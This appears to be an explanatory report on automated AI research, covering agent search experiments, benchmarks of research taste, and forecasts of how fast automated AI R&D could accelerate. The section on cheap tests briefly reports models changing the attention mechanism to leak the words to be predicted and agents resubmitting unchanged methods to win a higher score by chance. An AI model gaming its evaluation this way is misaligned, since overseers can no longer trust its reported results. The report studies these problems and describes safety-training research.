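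In these logs, GPT-5's proposals for the speedrun that only changed settings reached an average loss of 3.254, almost the same as the starting recipe's 3.255. Its proposals for new algorithms averaged 3.894, which is much worse. But the best new algorithm reached 3.170, while the best change of settings reached only 3.195. This is partly because GPT-5 proposed more than five times as many algorithms, and partly because their results varied more. A lab that compared the two kinds of proposal by their averages would choose changes of settings and miss the best result.

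The Stanford researchers ran into this problem when they used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to propose better ideas. Training improved its average idea but not its best one. Versions of two simple ideas made up 51 of its 128 proposals for the speedrun at the start of training and 119 of 128 by the end. Training had rewarded the model for avoiding failures, so it stopped making the risky proposals that a search depends on.

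### How soon the gains run out

In the Stanford experiments, only Claude Opus 4.5's results kept improving with more rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found its best mathematics recipe in round 2, and GPT-5's results also levelled off early. The apple-picking model predicts such a plateau once agents have found the methods within their reach.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 searches of 100 rounds each. The searches covered mathematics and programming problems, not AI methods, but they used the same loop as searches for AI methods. Progress typically came in a few jumps followed by long flat stretches. The winning program was usually only four to six changes away from the starting one, so most trials did not lead to it.

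A search can end with a flat stretch even if the agents haven't run out of good ideas. If 100 trials are independent draws, half of all searches will find their best result in the first 50. In the programming problems, the typical search found its best result after 49% of its budget, about as expected from independent draws. In mathematics, the typical search found it after 75%, which suggests that those searches were still building on earlier results.

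A better test would restart the same agents from their best result, and then start a stronger model from that point. If the agents find almost nothing and the stronger model quickly finds improvements, the agents' ability was limiting progress. If both struggle, good variants may be rare.

Searches also wasted trials. Agents most often tuned numerical settings, although structural changes, efficiency improvements and outside software libraries were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines of code they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Better records of past trials could therefore raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same.

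According to Cunningham and Shetty, two contributions from AI systems cut training time in the nanoGPT speedrun by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Recent human records were mostly small improvements too, so small gains alone don't show that agents have reached their limit. The evidence supports diminishing returns within a single search by a given model, but it is much weaker evidence about returns across successive generations of models.

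### Agents against 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared agents' methods with the ideas of human safety researchers. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train it out of a small model.

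Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Its score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved results on all of them. Methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities were excluded. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

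The 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. Each had up to eight hours but could not test and revise an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The agents had far more attempts than the researchers, so this result doesn't show that the agents' ideas were better. Each winning method was the best of roughly 150, while the researchers contributed about four ideas per behaviour. If both had drawn ideas from the same pool, the agents would have won all seven comparisons about 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

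However, agents have the advantage of cheaper attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents can search for 48 hours for $960, excluding the cost of processors, while one researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours. In the search models, agents can outperform researchers by running more trials, even if each idea is no better than a human's.

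Agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs in which they chose their own direction. Access to earlier work seemed to matter more. Without the forum where agents shared results, the score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. Without a review of the literature, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. These results fit models of selection with inheritance, but each condition ran only once, so chance could explain much of the difference.

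### How new the designs are

Agents in the same study mostly settled on one approach per problem. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, measured how much agents' methods differ from human ones. They chose six tasks: recognising birds in photos, recognising emotions in text, two tasks on networks of linked items and two on forecasting. They collected 327 human leaderboard entries for these tasks, with papers and any available code. Language models sorted the design choices in each task's entries into modules, and human experts corrected the result.

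A method's position in this *design space* is its list of choices, one per module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. In the six-module example, two recipes that differ only in optimiser and data mix are at distance 2. Differences in settings, such as the learning rate, don't count.

Yang and colleagues tested six agents. Three used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek 4 Pro or GLM 5.2. The others were Codex and MLEvolve, both with GPT-5.5, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the results don't describe the best current agents.

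Each agent attempted every task with and without a prepared set of human papers and code, for a total of 72 configurations. It had 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten methods. Agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 configurations: eight in emotion recognition, one in bird recognition and one in weather forecasting. In all ten, the best method was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models.

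Of the agents' methods, 45.3% had exactly the same design as a human one, and another 28.4% differed from the nearest human method in one module. By comparison, in a space like the six-module example with 55 published recipes, about the average number of human entries per task, a random recipe would match a published one only 0.35% of the time and come within one module at most 9% of the time. Agents also repeated their own designs. In a typical configuration, up to ten attempts covered only three or four designs.

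The agents mostly copied from memory. They opened only 5.4% of the references they received. Agents with internet access searched for existing methods for their task in only 2 of 60 configurations. Having the references improved the result in 20 of 36 comparisons and worsened it in 15.

Yang and colleagues also report that 96.8% of the methods lay inside the human-derived design space, but this figure is less informative than it sounds, because they expanded the space to include agents' choices that no human entry contained, as long as those choices fitted an existing module. An agent could therefore invent an excellent new optimiser and stay inside the space.

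By this standard, most human papers would probably count as recombination too. The Transformer consisted mostly of known parts, as did most of the new drugs in Teng's study. The human entries can't serve as a comparison, because they define the space. A fair test would build the space from papers published before a certain date and then place later human papers in it. Yang and colleagues report no such test.

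The exact copies are better evidence of imitation, because researchers can rarely publish a method that already exists. But the agents' task was to get a high score, and copying a good method is a sensible way to do that. Chen and colleagues found that agents can produce more unusual methods when required to. In two extra runs, the system accepted a proposal only if a language model judged it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human ideas scored 36 and 41, so even without the filter, the agents' winning methods were about as novel as the researchers' ideas, as judged by a language model.

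The two unusual methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but in open-ended safety audits one did much better and the other did worse. In the study by Yang and colleagues, none of the 23 methods outside the design space ranked in the top quarter for its task, though about six would have if they had been as good as the rest. A new structure may do badly at first because nobody has tuned it, and ten attempts in 24 hours leave little time for tuning.

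Some evidence suggests that models can also go beyond what they have read. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, models without access to a literature search proposed several ideas that closely resembled papers from the previous three months, which were probably too recent for the models to have learned from. The experiments support the view that agents recombine known parts by default, but they don't show that this is all agents can do.

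### A simulated year of research

If agents did most AI research, the variety of the whole field would matter more than the originality of any one method. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated a year of AI papers starting in October 2024. For each day, their program drew the number of new papers, put together a team of authors for each and chose the earlier work that the team would build on. GPT-5 then wrote each paper's title and abstract. The new papers joined the literature, so later ones could build on them.

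Ajith and colleagues ran the simulation six times and compared the results with real papers from the same months. They used a language model to rate how similar each paper in a sample was to its ten closest neighbours. The simulated papers were less diverse than the real ones. They also became less novel over the year when the comparison included earlier simulated papers, but this decline largely disappeared when they were compared with the real literature from before the simulation.

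Ai2's *PreScience* (2026), a summary from the institute that led the study, explains that each simulated paper was about as different from past research as a real one would be, but the simulated papers resembled one another. The simulated teams and the earlier work they chose were more varied than the real ones. The narrowing happened when GPT-5 turned them into new contributions. This is a problem for recombination models that measure a field's potential by its number of ingredients, because a searcher with varied ingredients can still keep producing similar results.

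The simulation probably exaggerates the problem. One model with one set of instructions wrote every paper, whereas the real papers from that year had about 129,000 authors. Nobody ran any experiments, so the simulation produced variants without selecting among them. Real results might have pushed the simulated field in new directions, or they might have narrowed it further by concentrating work on whichever method performed best. Newer models, or a mixture of several, could also produce more varied papers than GPT-5 did.

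### What cheap tests leave out

Automated search depends on a score that is hard to cheat. While developing their speedrun task, the Stanford researchers several times caught models changing the attention mechanism so that it leaked the words to be predicted. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier studies also allowed cheating. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem.

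Even searches that don't game the score can overfit to it. Pelleriti and colleagues checked programs on hidden tests after agents had improved them on public ones. Two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of their programming problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

Short trials on small models also miss changes that help only at larger scale. Retesting the successful changes on a larger model, as Karpathy did, removes those that don't work there, but it can't recover changes that the small test rejected. The Stanford researchers did not check whether their recipes work at larger scale.

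Some research has no quick test. Chen and colleagues note that certain safety failures may appear only when agents work for days. A search with 150 trials takes 75 hours of training at half an hour per trial, but would take 450 days at three days per trial. Running trials in parallel would shorten the wait, but it would not reduce the total computation, and fewer earlier results would be available to guide later trials.

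Some AI research has no reliable score to guide a search. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the work of making AI safe consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check. AI agents doing this work could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, even without trying to deceive anyone. More trials wouldn't help, because the search would keep selecting work that looks convincing, whether or not it is correct.

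These limits affect some parts of AI research more than others. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where a test takes little compute, and less well at pretraining, where it takes a lot of compute to find out whether a change works at scale. The success rates in these experiments come mostly from problems that can be scored quickly and automatically, so they are probably higher than the rate for AI research as a whole.

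## How well researchers and models choose what to test

A lab can test almost every idea it has when a trial takes five minutes, but when a trial takes days on many processors, it can test only a few, and its progress depends on which ones it picks. Economists have modelled this choice as a ranking problem, and several recent studies measure how well people and AI models choose. The studies' results differ widely, mainly because they use different definitions of a good choice.

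### Ranking ideas before testing them

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) describes research as a *prioritised search*. A researcher, a theory or an AI system predicts each idea's chance of success, and the lab tests the ideas in order, starting with the most likely to succeed. It stops when an idea succeeds, or when the next idea's chance of success, multiplied by the value of a success, is less than the cost of a test.

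Suppose a lab has four ideas with chances of 30%, 20%, 10% and 4%, and a test costs 5% of what a success is worth. The lab should test the first three in order, stopping as soon as one works, and skip the fourth because its chance of success is too low to justify the cost. At least one of the three will work with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. The lab expects to run 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 2.26 tests, so its expected profit is 0.496 − 0.05 × 2.26, or 38% of the value of a success.

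A lab that can't tell the four ideas apart has to test them in random order. The table shows both labs' profits, as shares of the value of a success, at three costs.

| Cost of a test | Profit with ranking | Profit without ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38.3% | 36.0% |
| 15% | 18.5% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 5.0% | 0 (no test is worth running) |

Ranking ideas barely matters when tests are cheap. At a cost of 15%, ranking almost quadruples the profit, and at 25% only the lab with a ranking should test anything. Above 30%, the ranking is useless because even the best idea isn't worth testing.

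AI labs usually want many improvements rather than one, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are good, and can afford 50 tests. If it chooses at random, it finds one good idea on average. If it ranks the ideas well enough that good ones are ten times as common among those it tests, it finds ten. Finding ten by chance would take about 500 tests, so the ranking saves 450 tests, worth $4,500 at $10 each or $45 million at $100,000 each. A lab with very cheap tests could try all 1,000 ideas and find all 20 good ones without any taste.

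Better predictions can reduce the number of tests a lab runs. If a better predictor gave the four ideas chances of 50%, 10%, 3% and 1%, the lab would test at most two at the 5% cost. Its chance of success would rise to 55%, and it would run 1.5 tests on average. In other cases, better predictions make more ideas worth testing. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect that labs may gain little from better predictions unless they also invest in testing.

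The best idea to test first may be one that is less likely to work. Suppose one idea has a 10% chance of a gain worth 10 and another has a 50% chance of a gain worth 2. Both are worth 1 on average, but a lab that needs only one of them should test the 10% idea first, because a gain of 10 would let it skip the other test. The small model that the Stanford researchers trained to propose better ideas instead learned to avoid risky ones.

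The model assumes that tests never give false positives, which is rarely true of AI experiments. It also starts from a fixed list of ideas, and no ranking can make up for a poor list. The model therefore leaves out part of what people call taste, which is thinking of good ideas.

### Experts and models on the same tasks

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently people and models use experiments. They wrote eight AI research tasks, on topics such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist hostile prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn the solutions. In a sample task left out of the test, the goal is to choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages.

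The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. A monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions itself. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 processor.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had research experience related to their task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the standard for comparison.

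The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The last column of the table compares final scores on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
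| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the experts' level. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because it compares their best attempt with a model's average over six attempts. Each expert attempt cost about $9,100, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5.

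The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Scores probably rise slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a small lead in score can correspond to many hours of computing. Forecasters who treat taste as a multiplier on experiment compute will prefer the compute multiplier, but a model with 2.3 times the taste by that measure doesn't necessarily produce results 2.3 times as good.

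The experts still accounted for random variation better than Fable 5.1. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Experts also usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

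Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, along with the experts' submissions, by originality. It found no component that was new to the literature in either group. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published components, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% changed a component's structure. These tasks reward skill at combining known methods, so results on them are weak evidence about the judgement that leads to a new optimiser or architecture.

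Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict results, the skill that prioritised search depends on most. For each of 1,173 experiments, models saw a description, along with the earlier experiments from the same attempt and their scores, and had to predict the new score. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 times the typical change between experiments, and chance variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. Recent models have closed about half of the gap between those two errors. They can therefore skip some experiments whose results they can foresee, but they still have to run many.

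### Judging proposals without results

Many research proposals have no score to predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher rated at least two points apart with strong confidence.

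Models agreed with these preferences between 41% and 60% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed most often. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing gives a score between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20, so the best result is barely distinguishable from chance, and all the others fall within the range expected from guessing.

Experts agree less often in general than the 77% suggests, because that figure covers only pairs chosen for a clear preference. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs of proposals written for the same question. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals. A language model classified the causes of disagreement from transcripts of the discussions and attributed some to haste.

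| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

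More careful reading would correct the misreadings, and a literature search would fill the gaps in knowledge. Different expectations are harder to resolve, because somebody would have to run the experiments. Different weights might remain even then, since two researchers can expect the same results and still disagree about whether they matter.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) uses citations instead of experts' opinions. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by *citation velocity*, the number of new citations per month over their first 15 months. A model reads short summaries of the ideas, two at a time, and picks the one it expects to gain citations faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly. When Gemini could read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking correlated at 0.53 with the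 real one, but those sections often discuss the results.

Citation velocity is a weak measure of whether an idea was worth testing. A paper can gain citations because its authors are famous, or because its method suits popular benchmarks and hardware. The study also started from papers with at least 20 citations, which left out nearly all failures. It didn't test any people, so the models' low scores could mean that they lack research taste or that nobody can predict citations from a summary.

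### Why the measurements disagree

TasteVal suggests that the best models choose experiments better than experts do, while TASTE suggests that they can hardly judge proposals at all. One reason for the difference is that TasteVal scores choices by their outcomes, whereas TASTE scores them by whether they match researchers' preferences. If researchers preferred the better proposal in only 60% of pairs, a model that always picked the better one would score 60%, the same as Fable 5. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the real figure is unknown. Anthropic, which published TASTE, says it looked for cases where people agree because such work is hard to judge.

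Poor judgment explains the models' low scores better than insight that the researchers missed. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places, though the order should not matter. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs.

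TasteVal and TASTE also differ in how much feedback they give. In TasteVal, a model typically proposes more than 20 experiments and sees most of the results, so it can recover from a poor first choice. In TASTE, it judges once and sees no results. To reduce the feedback in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, the drops could be chance. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with them under equal conditions. But a loss of about half fits the explanation that much of the models' apparent taste comes from reacting to clear scores.

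Some models chose badly even when they had clear scores. Jaffe and Sherburn found that older models such as o1 often struggled to improve much on their first solution and mostly tried different settings for it. Another older model, o3, sometimes failed to submit its best solution as its final one. The strongest models made this mistake less, but it would be serious in an automated search, where a model often decides which results to build on.

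A third kind of test uses real research sessions. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic compared the next step a model proposed with the step the human researcher took. Claude Opus 4.7's step was judged better in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. This test is closer to daily research work than either benchmark, but it still depends on the judge's opinion, and a step that looks better may not lead to a better result.

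### General judgement or local experience

These studies bear on a dispute about what research taste is. If it is mostly general reasoning, a more capable model will choose better experiments in every field. If it comes mostly from running many experiments in one area, a new model will have to learn it again in each area, and the cost of those experiments will limit how fast the model improves.

The argument for relying on experience is that nobody can deduce from first principles how a new architecture will behave, so researchers learn which changes tend to matter by trying them. They rarely write these lessons down, so a model that learns from published papers misses many of them. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history* describes a genome-editing group at Cambridge that now records its discussions about which experiments to run and why. The group's leader, Alasdair Russell,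 considers such discussions especially valuable.

TasteVal gives some support to the view that choosing what to test is a general skill. Models did well on tasks that were new to them, and their multipliers rose with their general capabilities. Extra reasoning seemed to help even when a model's knowledge stayed the same. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest, though the intervals overlap. When it had to keep thinking while experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance when to abandon an experiment, which are habits that would help in any field.

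But a model's multiplier often differed between tasks by a factor of ten or more, which is hard to explain if taste is a single general skill. Some of the variation may come from the tasks, since the same lead in score can save many hours on one task and few on another. Baig and colleagues also recommend that future studies ask researchers to judge only proposals from their own narrow specialities. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's developers distinguishes taste in areas where results are easy to check from taste in areas where they aren't. The developer doubts that training on one hard-to-check benchmark would carry over easily to others, because if it did, models would already be much better.

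General reasoning and experience probably both matter in choosing what to test. Reasoning helps a researcher design a clean comparison and notice a suspicious result, while experience supplies the expectations that reasoning starts from. *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, or choosing which problem to work on, from tactical taste, or choosing how to attack it. TasteVal measures only tactical taste.

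Expectations from experience can also become outdated. A researcher who spent years tuning LSTMs might have learned to distrust Adam, a lesson that would have been wrong for Transformers. As a rough illustration, if a researcher runs 100 experiments a year and a fifth of everything they have learned becomes obsolete each year, their useful experience will level off at 500 experiments' worth. If the field moves twice as fast and two-fifths becomes obsolete each year, it will level off at 250. Automated research could therefore weaken human taste by speeding up the field. AI agents would face the same problem, but they could run far more experiments and share every result.

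A direct test of whether experience improves the choice of experiments would give the same tasks to experts in the relevant area, equally able researchers from other areas, and models with and without access to records of past experiments. TasteVal can't settle this because all its experts had worked on related problems. It also has too few attempts per task to show how much better the best researchers are than typical ones. Jaffe and Sherburn report large differences between people, but one attempt per person isn't enough to tell skill from luck.

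### Good ideas that nobody tests

None of these studies measures how often researchers drop ideas that would have worked. In the example with 1,000 ideas, the lab tests 50 and finds ten good ones, so it has good reason to be satisfied with its ranking. But there are ten more good ideas among the 950 it never tested, and the lab can't tell from its records whether it missed ten or a hundred.

The lab could check its judgement by testing a random sample of the ideas it rejected. But only about 1 in 95 of those is good, so the lab would probably find one or two good ideas in a sample of 100, and could easily find none. Those 100 tests would cost twice as much as the original search. Few labs will spend that much to check their own judgement, especially when tests are expensive and judgement matters most.

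The mistakes can also persist, because a lab that improves its predictions using only the ideas it chose to test will never discover that it was wrong about a whole class of ideas it always rejects. Agrawal and colleagues allow for this by letting a lab run some tests to improve its predictions, even if the ideas tested are unlikely to succeed. A lab might, for example, test ideas from parts of the search space where it has little data. On a benchmark that measures only how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score, those tests would look like poor taste unless they helped the researcher within the same 40 hours.

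## How forecasts use search models

Most forecasts of AI progress reduce the search to a few parameters, most importantly the returns to research effort, and then calculate what happens when AI systems do the research. They rarely simulate individual trials. Small changes in these parameters can change the forecast from slowing progress to explosive progress, and the available data are compatible with both.

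### Fitting the law to real software

Epoch AI fitted the forecasters' law to five kinds of software and estimated the returns to research effort, λ/β, for each. The best data come from the chess engine Stockfish, because its developers log their tests of proposed changes. The number of tests can therefore be used to measure effort, which is about as close as such studies get to counting trials. For Stockfish, the estimated returns were 0.83 (standard error 0.15, 95% interval about 0.54 to 1.12). At 0.83, doubling the total number of tests makes the engine about 1.8 times as efficient.

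For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solver, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate of efficiency for each field and a count of the researchers who published on it. The median estimates all exceeded 1, but none by a statistically significant margin. Estimates for the whole US economy are much lower, about 0.25 to 0.32.

Counting researchers instead of trials can inflate the estimated returns to research effort. Suppose a field doubles its research staff, and faster computers let each researcher run twice as many trials. If efficiency quadruples, the returns are 2 if effort is measured in researchers, but only 1 if it is measured in trials. The lower figure is the safer guide to a future where AI systems do the research on fixed hardware, because faster computers would no longer add trials.

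Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for language models. Training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, and the number of words a model of given quality could process per dollar doubled about every 3.6 months. The first figure leaves out gains from post-training, while the second includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so Forethought assumes a doubling time between the two, 6 months. It concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which puts the returns above 1.

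If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, the returns equal the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of effort's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both growth rates. For effort, staff numbers at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The table shows the returns implied by four estimates of efficiency growth.

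| Yearly growth in efficiency | Returns if effort doubles each year | Returns if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale) | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (the 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues) | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 10-fold (Ho's 2026 estimate for all methods, including post-training) | 3.32 | 2.10 |

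Better measurements of efficiency would narrow this range, but forecasters also know little about research effort. Labs don't publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, so nobody can say how fast total effort has grown.

Researchers also can't estimate λ and β separately from steady growth. The ratio λ/β determines whether automated research accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly. With a λ of 1 and a β of 0.8, the returns are 1.25, and the growth rate doubles after efficiency has doubled 5 times. *GATE*'s values of 0.4 and 0.32 give the same returns, but the growth rate doubles only after 12.5 doublings of efficiency. To separate λ from β, researchers need data from periods when effort rose or fell sharply, which yearly averages hide.

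### When AI does all the research

Suppose AI systems do all of a lab's research on fixed hardware, so that effort is proportional to efficiency, and let λ be 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 13% less time than the one before if the returns are 1.25, and 19% more if they are 0.8.

| Doublings of efficiency | Total gain | Time needed with returns of 1.25 | Time needed with returns of 0.8 |
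|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 23 months | 3.6 years |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 35 months | 12 years |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 43 months | 82 years |

With the higher returns, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 46 months, so some physical limit must take effect before then. With the lower returns, progress never stops but keeps slowing down. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. After a year, efficiency has grown 4.5-fold with the higher returns and 3.6-fold with the lower, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in most measurements of efficiency.

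Epoch AI warns that this simple model overstates the case for acceleration if progress also depends on experiments and better software doesn't greatly reduce the resources they need.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of rapidly automated AI research, has built a model that treats experiments and judgement separately. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, it covers three stages: AI first automates coding, then reaches the research taste of the best human researcher, and then improves itself without human help. Its version of the forecasters' law is

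growth rate of efficiency = constant × efficiency^(−β) × research taste × experiment throughput.

Throughput is roughly the number of trials a lab runs, and taste is the average value of each trial. Throughput combines coding labour with experiment compute, and a shortage of either limits it. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Adding coders brings diminishing returns, so quadrupling their number only about doubles effective coding labour. Ten times as much experiment compute counts as about 4.5 times as much.

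The model assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution among human researchers. In the December 2025 version, someone at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. That percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI system's position on this scale rises in proportion to the logarithm of its effective compute. The developers estimated the rate of increase based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they surpass, and the lab's taste is the average over everyone who remains.

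Coding contributes less and less in the last stage because experiment compute runs short, so the fastest scenarios depend on taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If nothing else improves, the time taste needs for each further doubling changes by a factor of

2^(β/m − 1).

The median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. The parameter m corresponds to λ in the forecasters' law, and the returns are 0.79. But the developers are so unsure of the inputs that successive doublings get faster in 38% of their simulations.

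The developers have since brought their forecasts forward. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The original version estimated this date by extending a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes them twice as fast, that the speedup factor minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. On these estimates, the speedup would grow from 2-fold to 20-fold in about 21 months.

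The same update makes the simulated lab retrain its models before it can benefit from better methods, which makes very fast progress less likely.

In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tests how much of this detail is necessary. Its forecasting model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. That forecast doesn't require superhuman research taste, so taste matters more for the fastest scenarios than for whether automation arrives within a decade.

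### Choosing among 10,000 experiments

An earlier simulation from the *AI 2027* work did represent individual trials. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a program that creates a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, with random values for how long each takes to design, code, run and analyse, and for how much it would improve efficiency. Ten research teams choose experiments from the pool, and each team can have up to three running at once. Every finished experiment multiplies total efficiency by its gain, and the improved AI speeds up later work.

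AI shortens an experiment's run only by monitoring it better, so run time limits the speedup. Suppose each experiment takes six weeks of a team's work and two weeks to run. The team normally starts one every six weeks, because it can prepare the next while the last is running. If AI cuts the team's work to almost nothing and the team can run three experiments at once, it can finish three every two weeks, which is nine times as many. However fast the coding gets, the team can't exceed that rate without shorter runs or more parallel ones.

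In one model, a team with taste T looks at T random experiments and runs the one with the largest gain per unit of time. Taste therefore acts like extra draws that take no time, as in the repeated-trials models, and its value grows slowly as T rises. Suppose the value of experiments is lognormal and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. A team with taste 10 will typically pick an experiment worth 4.7 times the median, and a team with taste 100 will pick one worth 12 times the median. The AI Futures Model defines taste differently, so that ten times the taste means ten times the value per experiment.

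The simulation also makes the search easier than it really is. Teams make no errors in judging the experiments they look at, and all gains multiply, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that real gains overlap. Notes below the pseudocode list ways that later versions could let improvements complement or replace one another.

### Objections to the treatment of taste

In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one reader questioned treating a lab's taste as the average of its researchers' taste, since the best few people set the direction for everyone else. A developer replied that the team had planned to replace the average but ran out of time. A more faithful version would need a separate compute budget for every researcher and AI system, which would make the model much more complicated. The developer also said that the model leaves out how human and AI judgement might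 complement each other.

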